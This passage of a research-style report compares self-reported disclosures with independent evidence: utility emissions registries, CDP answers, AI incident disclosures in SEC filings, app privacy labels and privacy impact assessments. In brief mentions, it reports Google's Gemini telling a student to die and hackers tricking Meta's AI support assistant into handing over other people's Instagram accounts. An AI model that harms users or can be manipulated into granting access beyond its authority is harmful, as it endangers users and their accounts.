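Carbon dioxide from power stations is easier to check, because it depends closely on how much fuel they burn. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) studied a voluntary registry in which companies told the US Department of Energy how much they had reduced their greenhouse gas emissions. An earlier version of the study compared eight years of reports from electric utilities with detailed fuel data that the utilities had to file with a federal regulator, according to a University of Michigan press release, *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007).

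As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas utilities that stayed out of the registry reduced their emissions. In the earlier version, actual emissions had increased for 323 of the 550 reports, or 59%. The press release incorrectly described this as "about 60 percent of companies", even though one company could have submitted several of the reports.

Lyon said in the release that the problem was lax and inconsistent rules, not lying. A utility could report on a single project instead of the whole company. For example, if it cut 100,000 tonnes at one power station and added 300,000 at another, it could truthfully report a reduction of 100,000 tonnes while its total emissions rose by 200,000. An auditor who checked only the reported project would find nothing wrong. The utility could also choose its own baseline, including a hypothetical one.

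Kim and Lyon also found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, roughly the emissions per unit of output. This weakens the defence that participants, which tended to be large utilities with growing demand, might have emitted even more without the projects they reported.

Their explanation of why companies took part is less certain, because it changed between versions of the paper. In the 2007 version, participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups, but in the published paper, pressure from such groups made participation less likely. The comparison with fuel data does not depend on which version is right.

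The Energy Department revised its voluntary greenhouse gas reporting rules in 2006 to require figures for the whole company. In 2025 it proposed to rescind the provisions on reporting, certification and independent verification, according to Lewis (2025), *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*, a submission from a think tank that supports the repeal.

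### Checks on climate questionnaires

CDP's climate questionnaire is more like the AI forms, because companies worldwide answer it voluntarily. Its good reputation could tempt them to give misleading answers. In *Unmasking Strategic Disclosure*, Callery and Perkins (2017) asked whether companies use the credibility of voluntary disclosure schemes to gain an advantage over competitors without making substantive improvements.

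Stanny (2018), in *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP*, compared the emissions that the largest emitters among US utilities reported to CDP with the figures they had to report under a compulsory scheme. The CDP figures should have been higher, but for some companies they were lower. The companies also drew their reporting boundaries differently and used different accounting methods. For example, a utility that runs a power station but owns only 40% of it might count all of the station's emissions or just 40% of them. A company's two figures can therefore conflict even if it calculated both in good faith.

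Satellites provide a record that companies do not control. *Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) compared satellite observations of companies' facilities with the direct emissions the companies had reported. Among companies that under-reported, observed emissions were more than three times the reported total. This figure is weak evidence about companies in general because it covers only those that under-reported. If all the errors were random, half of the companies might report too much, and selecting the other half would still produce an alarming ratio. Errors can also make a company look worse than it is, and *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon) discusses companies that understate their environmental performance.

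Researchers can also find omissions by comparing a company's answers with one another. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes a study of 1,041 companies that had reported emissions targets to CDP. More than 700 reported the outcome, and around 12% of these had missed their 2020 targets. The other 320 stopped reporting on their targets or postponed them. The researchers examined 117 of these companies, which had promised to cut their total emissions by 2020, and found that 63% would have missed the target.

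If the 117 were typical of all 320, about 28% of the companies failed, more than twice the rate among those that reported an outcome. Companies that quietly dropped other kinds of target may have done better or worse. Still, a reader who assumed, following the unravelling argument, that silence meant failure would have been right about most of these 117 companies.

### Matching AI incidents to securities filings

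AI has no equivalent of fuel records, but three public databases collect reports of AI incidents, events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved and were registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

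The researchers checked whether each company had warned of the kind of harm that later occurred. They sorted both the incidents and the passages on AI in the companies' risk factors into 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the sorting. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's, at 0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

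Two incidents involving Alphabet, both from November 2024, illustrate the method. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings before and after the incident warned about that type of risk, so the researchers classed the incident as "covered". In the other, independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Neither filing warned about that type of harm, so the researchers classed the incident as "missed".

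Most of the 9,001 incidents did not involve a company registered with the SEC. The researchers could find suitable filings from both before and after the incident in 1,901 cases.

| Risk type in the filing before the incident | Risk type or incident in the next filing | Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Covered | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | Eventually disclosed | 99 | 5.2% |
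| Yes | No | Dropped | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | Missed | 950 | 50.0% |

Comparing company reports with recorded AI incidents can reveal omissions but hardly ever false statements, because a warning that AI "may" cause harm is true whether or not harm follows. The comparison is more like the study of climate targets that disappeared than the check on utilities' fuel.

### Which harms companies warn about

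The disclosure rate averaged 50% but varied widely between kinds of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped together 796 incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack. Companies disclosed the risk type, before or after the event, for 67% of them.

Another group contained 169 incidents that harmed society. Companies disclosed the risk type for only 2% of them. They disclosed it for none of the 65 cases of harm to the information ecosystem (such as the Turkish media's loss of traffic), 2 of the 64 cases of disinformation or surveillance, and 2 of the 40 cases in which AI concentrated power.

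Companies that write more about AI might simply have more system failures. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. Suppose a company had six system failures and four harms to society in one year, and its filings covered only system failures. Six of the ten incidents would match the filings. After shuffling, six would still match, but at random, so the expected match rate would be 60% for both groups, instead of 100% for the system failures and zero for the harms to society.

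Across 1,000 shuffles of the real data, 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society matched an earlier filing. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The 62% is lower than the 67% above because it leaves out risks that companies disclosed only afterwards. The overall rate stayed at 45%, but shuffling labels within a company and year can barely change that rate. The gap between 29% and 1% is better evidence that the kind of harm matters.

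Individual companies were also more likely to have warned about system failures than about harms to society. Alphabet had warned in advance about the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures, but in none of its harms to society. The figures were 60% and zero for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms that can cost them money. People can complain or claim compensation when a company violates their privacy, but nobody in particular can sue over a decline in the quality of public information. The filings give this argument some support. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the broad area of AI safety and system failures, the relevant passages named only the company as a potential victim.

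The explanation fits some companies poorly. Amazon disclosed the relevant type of risk in its filings for only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72, even though the failures had harmed the companies as well as other people. The researchers suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. They did not measure what any incident cost, so they cannot confirm this or tell whether harms to society cost the companies little, or cost them a lot and went undisclosed.

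### Why fewer incidents are now missed

The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. It fell even more for discrimination and toxic content that affected groups of people or society, from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For harms to society at large, it fell only from 99% to 96%.

Companies seldom added a risk because of their own experience, so these figures may reflect less progress than they suggest. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a type of risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of the same type at that company. More than a quarter of the 972 fell in the first three months of 2024, the first annual reporting season after ChatGPT had been available for a full year, and these were spread across many types of risk. Companies were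 apparently responding to the general attention to AI.

Companies can improve the figures by warning of more risks, without making their warnings more informative. Studies cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that warned of cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so the warnings helped investors judge the risk. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their exposure, and the link weakened. An AI company that listed all 24 risk types in every filing would have warned of every incident, but investors could not tell from the filings which of those risks it actually faced.

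Tesla's advance warnings did reflect a particular danger, and its filings explicitly mentioned crashes involving its driver-assistance features. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk type before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% for Alphabet and 41% for Meta. Tesla's incidents are also less varied than Alphabet's, which makes them easier to anticipate.

### What companies wrote after an incident

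Few companies reported specifics after an AI incident. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged after 45% of the 845 covered incidents, and after another 44% they made changes that added nothing about the type of risk. Only 23 incidents led to wording that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. Of all 1,901 incidents, the companies themselves reported 33, or 1.7%.

In January 2026, for example, Meta warned investors about attacks on AI agents. In April, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Meta revised its warning afterwards without acknowledging that the risk had materialised.

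In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from one of the three databases to 21 listed American companies, then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. They fixed the main categories and analyses in advance, which left less room to choose a method that gives a striking result.

The companies specifically identified four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. For three more, they disclosed a related lawsuit or official proceeding without clearly describing the incident. They used generic language about a similar technology or harm for 278 incidents and disclosed nothing related to the remaining 22.

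The incidents that appeared in company reports had mostly led to large costs or legal action. Zillow, an online property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure or a disclosed legal consequence.

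Severe incidents did not appear significantly more often than minor ones, but with seven cases the researchers could have detected only a very large difference. The three cases of legal consequences are also uncertain, because a second coder put each in another category.

A search could miss an oddly worded disclosure, so Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents that seemed to be undisclosed. They found no disclosures that the search had missed. Because they checked only 40, up to about 7% of the incidents that seemed undisclosed could still have been disclosed. Even then, companies would have left out roughly nine in ten incidents.

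Both studies use the same incident database, and the same companies dominate both, including Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. Their similar results are therefore only partly independent.

### How generous the matching is

The two studies disagree widely on how often companies disclose something relevant, because they set different standards for a match.

| What a filing had to mention | Study | Share of incidents |
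|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | Chincholikar and Chawla | 1.3% |
| The incident, its legal consequences, or both the same technology and the same harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 29.6% |
| The same one of 24 risk types | Allmendinger and colleagues | 49.7% |
| The same one of seven broad risk areas | Allmendinger and colleagues | 57.3% |
| Any harm from AI | Allmendinger and colleagues | 74.5% |
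| The incident, its legal consequences, or either the same technology or the same harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 92.8% |

Matching by risk type gives companies credit for general warnings. Two AI coders reread a sample of 94 covered incidents alongside the matching passages, and each judged that the passage described the harm in 89 cases. But the main coder classed only 46 of these matches, 26 of them Tesla's, as specific to the kind of system or use involved. The remaining matches were general. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot invented answers in long conversations, the incident counted as covered because Microsoft had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed".

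That sentence is boilerplate by almost any standard. If the sample is representative, companies had given a specific warning for about 22% of the 1,901 incidents, about half the official figure of 44.5%.

The contrast between system failures and harms to society is smaller when the categories are broader. With seven broad risk areas instead of 24 types, the missed share of harms to society falls from 98% to 58%, while that of system failures stays at 33%. If any mention of harm from AI is enough, the missed shares are 33% for harms to society and 20% for system failures. Allmendinger and colleagues defend the narrower types because the broad areas put unlike harms together, so a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media. This is a good reason to prefer the 24 types, but the figure of 2% coverage for harms to society depends on them.

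### Materiality and press coverage

A company that omits an incident has not necessarily broken any rule. A misleading search result, for example, is unlikely to be material for a company as large as Alphabet. Both teams say that their results do not show violations. Since materiality concerns shareholders, the near-absence of harms to society in company reports reflects what companies are asked more than how honestly they answer.

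Materiality is a weaker excuse for how companies describe a risk than for leaving it out. Once a company has decided that investors should know about a risk, it can mislead them by describing the risk as only a possibility after it has occurred, and this has led to enforcement cases.

It also cannot explain gaps in model cards, which have no such limit. *The AI model risk catalog* (Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared model cards with recorded incidents. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, it found that developers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation, and that researchers neglect these risks too. If researchers with nothing to sell overlook the same harms, some of the developers' omissions are probably due to ignorance or habit. Developers may also think more about how a model could fail at its intended task than about what a criminal could do with it.

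Companies missed 42% of the fraud and manipulation incidents in their securities filings as well. In most of these cases, someone else had misused the system, for instance to run fake advertisements on Facebook, and the victims bore the losses. A developer can therefore overlook fraud in a model card and have little financial reason to mention it in an annual report.

The incident databases also have gaps, because they rely heavily on the press. Journalists pay more attention to large, English-speaking companies, and five companies account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. When Chincholikar and Chawla removed the five companies with the most incidents, only 53 incidents remained, and 92.5% of those still had no specific disclosure. Neither study covers private companies, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the larger study except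 Alphabet.

Reliance on the press also limits how well the studies can detect concealment. An incident that a company kept secret appears in neither the database nor the filing, so the studies cannot count it as an omission. The omissions they do find are of incidents that investors could already read about. The pollution studies, by contrast, used monitors and fuel records that covered plants whether or not a journalist had visited them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, which could produce a comparable record for AI, but it does not require providers to publish those reports.

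## App privacy labels compared with the data apps send

Researchers can check an app's privacy label by running the app and recording what data it sends. This makes privacy labels the closest thing to a large test of self-answered questionnaires. The questions are fixed, about a million apps in Apple's store alone have labels, and the stores do little to check the answers.

### What developers have to declare

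On Apple's form, a developer can state that an app collects no data. Otherwise, the developer chooses from 32 kinds of data, such as precise location or email address, and six purposes, such as advertising or making the app work. The answers must also cover any code in the app from other companies. Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone and the recipient stores it for longer than it takes to answer the immediate request (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022, *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*).

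Many developers were slow to add labels because Apple required them only for new and updated apps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding iOS Privacy Nutrition Labels*, tracked all 1.4 million apps in the US App Store and found that 51.6% still had no label in November 2021. Only 2.7% of the older apps had gained one without an update. By January 2024, about 995,000 of 1.2 million apps (83%) had a label, according to *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024).

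### How researchers catch a false label

To test a label, researchers route an iPhone's internet connection through a computer that decrypts and records the traffic. They install the app, open it and search the traffic for data they know the phone holds. If they find data the developer did not declare, the label is probably false.

The advertising identifier, a long string of letters and digits that Apple's software assigns to a phone, is convenient to look for in the data an app sends. Companies can use it to follow one person across many apps. In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) recorded the identifier as the phone passed it to the app of TED, the conference organiser, then found the same string in the data the app sent out. A developer whose app does this should declare "Device ID" on the label.

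Xiao and colleagues used TED only to illustrate the method and did not report its label as false. They found a false label on CloudMall, an app for coupons and price comparisons. Its developer declared only diagnostic data, used for analytics, but the app also sent device identifiers to Adjust, a supplier of advertising and analytics software, and user IDs and email addresses to Google Analytics.

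Researchers who capture an app's traffic cannot see what happens to the data after it arrives. Under Apple's definition, a company that deleted an identifier immediately could truthfully say it had not collected that identifier. Koch and colleagues call this a loophole, but they consider sending the data a strong sign that someone then uses it.

### Why one study found 16% and another 67%

Koch and colleagues found that at least 276 of 1,687 apps, or 16%, sent data that their developers had not declared. Xiao and colleagues found false or incomplete labels on 3,423 of 5,102 apps, or 67%. Both teams tested iPhone apps from around the same time, so the difference comes mainly from how they chose the apps and how thoroughly they checked them.

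| | Koch and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of apps | Most popular in each category, German store | Mostly apps with warning signs, American store |
| Use of each app | Left open for one minute | Automatic taps and swipes for three minutes |
| Data searched for | 18 planted items, in plain text | Data the phone supplied, also in common encodings, and 197 keywords |
| Wrong purposes counted | No | Yes |
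| Share with false labels | 16% | 67% |

The 16% is low partly because Koch and colleagues divided by all the apps they tested, including 641 that had no label to violate and 30 for which they had no label information. Among the remaining apps, the share is about 27%.

The 67% is high because Xiao and colleagues chose apps that were more likely to have inaccurate labels. They started with 366,685 apps and drew their main sample from those that used sensitive phone functions, such as the one that returns the phone's location, or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. They also tested 400 apps with neither warning sign.

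| Uses sensitive phone functions | Label and policy disagree | Number of apps | False labels among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 140,944 | 72% |
| Yes | Yes | 20,318 | 66% |
| No | Yes | 33,058 | 69% |
| No | No | 172,365 | 10% |

Weighting the four rates by number of apps gives roughly 40% for the whole collection. These two adjustments narrow the gap from 16% versus 67% to about 27% versus 40%.

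Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the teams ran the apps. Koch and colleagues did not interact with an app after opening it, so they missed anything it would have sent after a user logged in or pressed a button. Xiao and colleagues' stricter rules on purposes explain very little of the gap, because 3,281 of their 3,423 apps had sent at least one undeclared kind of data.

Both figures are probably too low for the apps tested. When experts operated 81 of the apps in Xiao and colleagues' sample by hand, they found false labels on 64, while the automatic system flagged only 49. Some of the violations are minor, though. Developers most often left out diagnostic data, such as the phone's screen size or software version, which few users would consider private.

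### Comparisons with privacy policies

Running apps takes time, so other researchers have compared labels with privacy policies, which software can process in bulk. Ali and colleagues did this for 474,669 iPhone apps. They report that 97% of the apps whose developers claimed to collect no data had a privacy policy indicating that they did.

Ali and colleagues' detailed counts suggest a more cautious figure than 97%. Of the 172,924 apps that claimed to collect no data, 131,310 (76%) had a policy that described collecting data linked to users. Only 4,359 (2.5%) had a policy stating that the app collected nothing, so the 97% may include some unclear policies. Kollnig and colleagues examined apps directly and found tracking software in 80% of those that claimed to collect nothing, according to Ali and colleagues' summary.

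A policy can also overstate what an app does. Lawyers have a reason to write broadly, because a company is safer if its policy covers everything it might do. About 65% of the apps in the study had policies that resembled standard templates, and a single policy often covers a company's website and all of its products. ChowNow supplies 3,182 ordering apps to restaurants. A mismatch between label and policy may therefore mean the developer gave too little information on the label or too much in the policy.

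*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy labels and privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps in July 2026. Across 14 categories of data, the label and policy disagreed on 33% of the answers about collection and 31% of those about sharing. More than 90% of the apps had at least one mismatch.

Agreement on two-thirds of the answers overstates how well the two documents match, because many apps have nothing to declare in categories such as calendars. After a correction for chance agreement, the documents scored only about 0.31 out of 1 for collection and 0.16 for sharing. The sharing score is low partly because Google lets developers leave out transfers to service providers that handle data only on the developer's behalf, so "no data shared" can be correct even when the policy names several recipients.

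Developers also contradict themselves between app stores. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) analyzes 165,000 apps available for both iPhone and Android and reports that most apps with labels in both stores had inconsistent ones. Apple and Google define some terms differently, which could account for some of the inconsistencies.

An app's privacy label and privacy policy can agree and both be wrong, since the same company wrote them. Among apps that used sensitive phone functions, Xiao and colleagues found false labels on 72% of those whose label and policy agreed and 66% of those whose label and policy disagreed, so comparing the two documents would not have helped find the false labels. The comparison was much more useful for apps that did not use those functions, where 69% had false labels if the documents disagreed and 10% did if they agreed. An app store could use such comparisons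 to decide which apps to test, but not to approve labels without testing.

The same caution applies to an AI developer whose system card agrees with its answers to the OECD, because both documents may contain the same mistake.

### Developers who declare too much

Some developers declare more data than their apps appear to collect. In *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024), Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden examined the labels of 70 popular Android apps. They classed 11% as over-reporting, because the developer had declared every type of data or assigned most types to nearly every possible purpose. They classed 13% as under-reporting, because the developer had declared one type or none.

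These definitions identify suspicious answers, which are not necessarily false. The researchers then analysed the code, screens and permissions of 20 of the apps. Instagram had declared all 14 categories, but the researchers found no sign that it collected health data, calendar data or messages. Instagram lets users message each other, so the analysis clearly missed some data collection.

The messaging app Signal declared only the user's phone number on its privacy label. Khedkar and colleagues found that the app also handled contacts, location and other data, and concluded that it under-reported. But they counted any data the app could obtain, whereas Google exempts data that stays on the phone and end-to-end encrypted data, which only the sender and recipient can read. Signal is built around such encryption, so its short declaration may have been largely correct.

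Over-reporting is still a plausible defensive strategy. A company that ticks every box cannot be accused of leaving one out. It may lose a few privacy-conscious users, but that probably matters little to an app as popular as Instagram. Like boilerplate, such a label doesn't tell users which data the app really collects. Khedkar and colleagues did not ask developers about their motives, so they could not tell whether developers over-reported out of caution or confusion.

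Over-reporting is also harder to prove than under-reporting. Researchers who see an app send someone's location know that it can do so, but an app that doesn't send the location during a three-minute test might still send it later.

### False answers from suppliers

Developers usually build their apps partly from ready-made software kits. These kits come from other companies, show advertisements, count users or send notifications, and often collect data of their own. In the game apps that Xiao and colleagues tested, 97% of the undeclared data went to such third parties. Koch and colleagues also found that app makers rarely received the data themselves. Facebook was the most common recipient of the advertising identifier.

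A developer can try to find out what a kit collects by reading the supplier's guide to filling in the label. Of the 30 most popular kits in one part of Xiao and colleagues' data, 18 had such a guide. The researchers built sample apps with these kits and compared their behaviour with the guides. Seven guides were incorrect, three were incomplete and one was vague, for a total of 11 out of 18. (An earlier version of the paper, from June 2022, put the total at 14.)

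Flurry, an analytics kit, collected users' precise location unless the developer switched this off. Its guide did not tell developers to declare location, so even a developer who followed it carefully would have given a false answer. Xiao and colleagues found 76 apps with false labels that sent precise location to Flurry.

Facebook's software kit collected identifiers and approximate location by default, but its guide for developers said only that the company "may receive and process" certain data. Of the 908 apps that used the kit, 694 did not declare what it collected.

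Some app owners never see the privacy label form. Appy Pie sells a service that builds apps automatically. Xiao and colleagues found false labels on 15 of its apps, and all 15 labels listed no data collection. One of these apps, made for a beauty-treatment business, sent customers' precise location to Appy Pie's servers. The owner of such a business would have little reason to suspect this.

A company that builds a product on another developer's AI model is in a similar position when a customer asks how the developer trained the model. The company's answer can be no better than the information the developer provides.

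### Misunderstood terms

Developers who know what their apps do can still misread the questions. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues observed and interviewed 12 iPhone developers as they filled in labels. According to Ali and colleagues' account of the study, errors were common. Developers left out whole types of data, forgot about data that third parties used and failed to report that data was linked to users' identities. Many had trouble distinguishing "linked" data from data used for "tracking", a term with a narrower meaning on Apple's form than in everyday speech.

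Twelve people are too few to estimate how often each mistake occurs. But the sessions are direct evidence that developers can give false answers while trying to be truthful, which traffic recordings alone cannot show.

Some mistakes in Android labels also look like confusion. Khatun and colleagues found that 24% of 3,111 apps without a privacy policy were labelled as sharing data with others but not collecting any. A developer who wanted to deceive users would be unlikely to admit to sharing users' data.

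### Telling error from deceit

Errors on privacy labels are more often omissions than overstatements. In Khatun and colleagues' study, 23.7% of the answers about collection omitted something that the privacy policy disclosed, while 9.5% declared something that the policy did not mention. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive information, which gives developers a commercial reason to omit it. But developers also omit data flows that they do not know about, so the direction of the errors does not prove that they lied.

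How much control a developer had over data collection is more revealing. Xiao and colleagues found that some kits always collect certain data, some collect it unless the developer turns collection off, and some collect it only if the developer turns collection on. A developer could easily overlook what a kit does by default, but not something the developer had to program.

IUOE 513, an app for members of a trade union, sent Social Security numbers, employee IDs and the locations of job sites to OneSignal, a notification service, but its privacy label did not mention this. OneSignal receives such details only if the developer writes an instruction to send them, so a faulty guide does not excuse the omission. The developer might still have believed that data sent to a contractor did not have to be disclosed, or a colleague who didn't know about the instruction might have filled in the form.

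Other cases look more like evasion. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps whose developers said they needed data to make the app work but used it for advertising, which users find less acceptable. The researchers inferred these purposes with a statistical model that was right in about 94% of the cases they checked, so a few of these apps may be misclassified.

Another 169 apps passed private data through the phone's web browser. For instance, when a user opened Banco ABC Brasil's app, it launched the browser and put the user's precise location in the web address. The web page then sent the location to nine domains, including LinkedIn's advertising service. Apple does not require developers to declare data that users share while browsing the open web, so the bank could argue that its label followed the rules.

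None of these studies can estimate what share of false labels are lies, but they show that honest error is too common for a false label to be proof of deceit. The remedy depends on the cause. A correct guide from Flurry would have helped developers who did not know about the location data, but it would not have changed the answer of a developer who wanted to hide it.

### Whether the stores now check

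From the start, Apple warned developers that it could reject their updates or remove their apps if they failed to disclose accurately, according to CPO Magazine. But within weeks of the labels' launch, the Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler found several that were false. Satisfying Slime Simulator, a game whose developer claimed to collect no data, was sending details of users' phones to at least four outside companies, including Google and Facebook. Digital Trends, reporting on the same investigation, called checking the claims in millions of apps "an impossible task" for Apple's reviewers.

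That excuse is weak, because Xiao and colleagues tested about 600 apps a day on four iPhones, and at that rate 400 phones could test 1.2 million apps in 20 days. Automatic tests would miss some violations and wrongly flag some honest developers, so Apple would need staff to handle appeals. Some developers might also program their apps to hide violations during a test. Seven apps in Koch and colleagues' study already displayed a message saying they had detected a modified iPhone. Even so, Apple could easily catch simple cases. Koch and colleagues found 70 apps that tried to send the advertising identifier without declaring it for tracking, and Apple's software detects when an app requests that identifier.

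Google launched a paid service called Checks in 2022 to help developers complete their labels. It may be useful to developers who want to know what their apps collect, but nobody who wants to hide something has to buy it. Khatun and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Google still did not systematically verify labels. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Apple did not validate them either, and it is unclear whether that has changed. No study has compared the accuracy of labels before and after a store began to check them, so the effect of such checks on developers' answers is unknown.

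## Interviews and case comparisons: how impact assessments are filled in

Researchers can record an app's traffic to show that its privacy label is false, but this doesn't show how the developer came to write the label. They know more about how organisations complete impact assessments, because they have interviewed the people who fill them in and compared finished assessments with the projects they describe. Some governments also publish the forms that officials complete about their own AI systems.

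### What the forms cover and who completes them

Under the E-Government Act, a US federal agency must complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys a computer system that handles identifiable personal information. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the assessment, and the agency must publish it online if "practicable". *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) explains that White House guidance also requires the agency to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives, describe how it will reduce the risks and justify the final design. The agency must also name the choices it made as a result of the assessment, so an agency that changed nothing has to say so or evade the question.

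Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies as well as public bodies to carry out an impact assessment, but only where their use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. If an organisation finds a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority, according to *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024). The organisation does not have to publish the result of its assessment.

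*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries. Some thought the people running the project should write the assessment, while others preferred the data protection officer, an in-house or external adviser on privacy law. An American privacy engineer who had worked on more than 300 assessments said that one employee usually completed the form and occasionally asked other teams for facts. That employee may not know how the system works. Another interviewee described assessments written by lawyers with no technical knowledge.

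Five interviewees said organisations often did the assessment late, as an afterthought, when the design was harder to change. A Belgian consultant said organisations then set the document aside and forgot it, although other interviewees said they sent theirs to project teams or senior managers. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed publication, ten said assessments stayed internal and five said they published them.

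Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criteria for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Nine judged assessments partly by completeness, such as whether every question had an answer, and boilerplate would pass that test. The American engineer said it was very hard to know without testing how accurate the answers were, and that many privacy teams had nobody with auditing experience.

Some projects avoid a full assessment because of how someone answers the screening questions. An American consultant pointed out that an employee may say "no" when asked whether a project uses personal data, even if it does. The employee would find it harder to deny using names or biometric data if the form listed them.

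Wairimu and colleagues recruited interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, so their numbers cannot show how common any practice is. They also did not compare what people said with the assessments those people had written. A consultant who complains that clients start too late may be right, but also has a commercial interest in clients starting earlier. Interviews are better at revealing how an answer can go wrong, such as when a lone employee guesses at a technical detail, than at measuring how often this happens. They also cannot establish that an assessment made a project safer, because nobody can observe how the same project would have turned out without one.

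### Two agencies and the same technology

Bamberger and Mulligan came closer to a comparison by examining two US departments that considered putting radio chips in travel documents. Such chips can be read without contact, so a stranger might be able to collect their data or track the person carrying them. The State Department planned to use the chips in passports, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to use them in US-VISIT, its programme for recording foreign visitors.

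| | State Department | Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| Document | US passport | Arrival and departure form for foreign visitors |
| Data on the chip | Personal details and photograph | A number linked to a government database |
| Length of assessment | Less than two pages | Two assessments, 41 or 48 pages in total |
| Privacy risks | None mentioned | Threats and countermeasures set out in charts |
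| Senior privacy official | An administrator with other duties | A full-time chief privacy officer |
| Outcome | Launched a year late with added safeguards | Abandoned in 2007 |

(The paper gives both totals for Homeland Security's assessments.)

The State Department's assessment did not mention that the passport would contain a radio chip. Ignorance does not explain this omission, because internal documents released later show that officials were already discussing the secret reading of chips in January 2003. They did not request tests until February 2005, several months after completing the assessment.

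In its published proposal, the department argued that the data did not need encryption because the chip held only what was already printed in the passport. This overlooked that a thief could read the chip from a distance, without seeing the printed page. After public criticism, the department added encryption, shielding in the cover and a lock that admits only authorised readers. Outsiders therefore got the design improved despite the poor assessment, but only after the department had settled on the technology.

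Bamberger and Mulligan attribute Homeland Security's better assessments to three things. First, its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the head of the department and insisted that neither he nor the White House could edit her office's assessments. Second, she hired lawyers, technologists and other privacy specialists, and placed some of them in the teams running the programmes. Third, she helped to create an advisory committee of outside experts to whom officials had to explain their decisions.

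The committee is the least convincing explanation for the two assessments, because both date from 2004 and the department did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. Outside pressure may have mattered in other ways, since Kelly met privacy and immigration groups, and later assessments took up some of their concerns.

Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of Kelly's authority from that of her staff's expertise, because Homeland Security had more of both than the State Department did. Homeland Security was also new and had fewer settled habits to overcome. Much of the account of how Kelly gained her independence comes from an interview with her.

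The comparison is stronger in one respect than Bamberger and Mulligan suggest. They say the two departments faced an identical mandate, but also note that White House guidance let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held data only about foreigners. Homeland Security's duty was therefore arguably weaker, yet it wrote the longer assessments.

It is less clear how much those assessments changed the project. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the process greatly helped to expose the flaws that led the department to abandon the chips. But government auditors had found that the technology could not confirm that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. That problem was more basic, and ordinary testing might have ended the project anyway.

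### Audits and wider studies

Ranking the two departments by official completion figures would have put them in the wrong order. In the 2006 figures that Bamberger and Mulligan cite, Homeland Security had no compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one. The State Department reported complete or current assessments for 151% of its systems, an impossible figure that the researchers attribute to a difference in terminology. Homeland Security had written an unusually thorough assessment for one prominent programme while neglecting most of its other systems.

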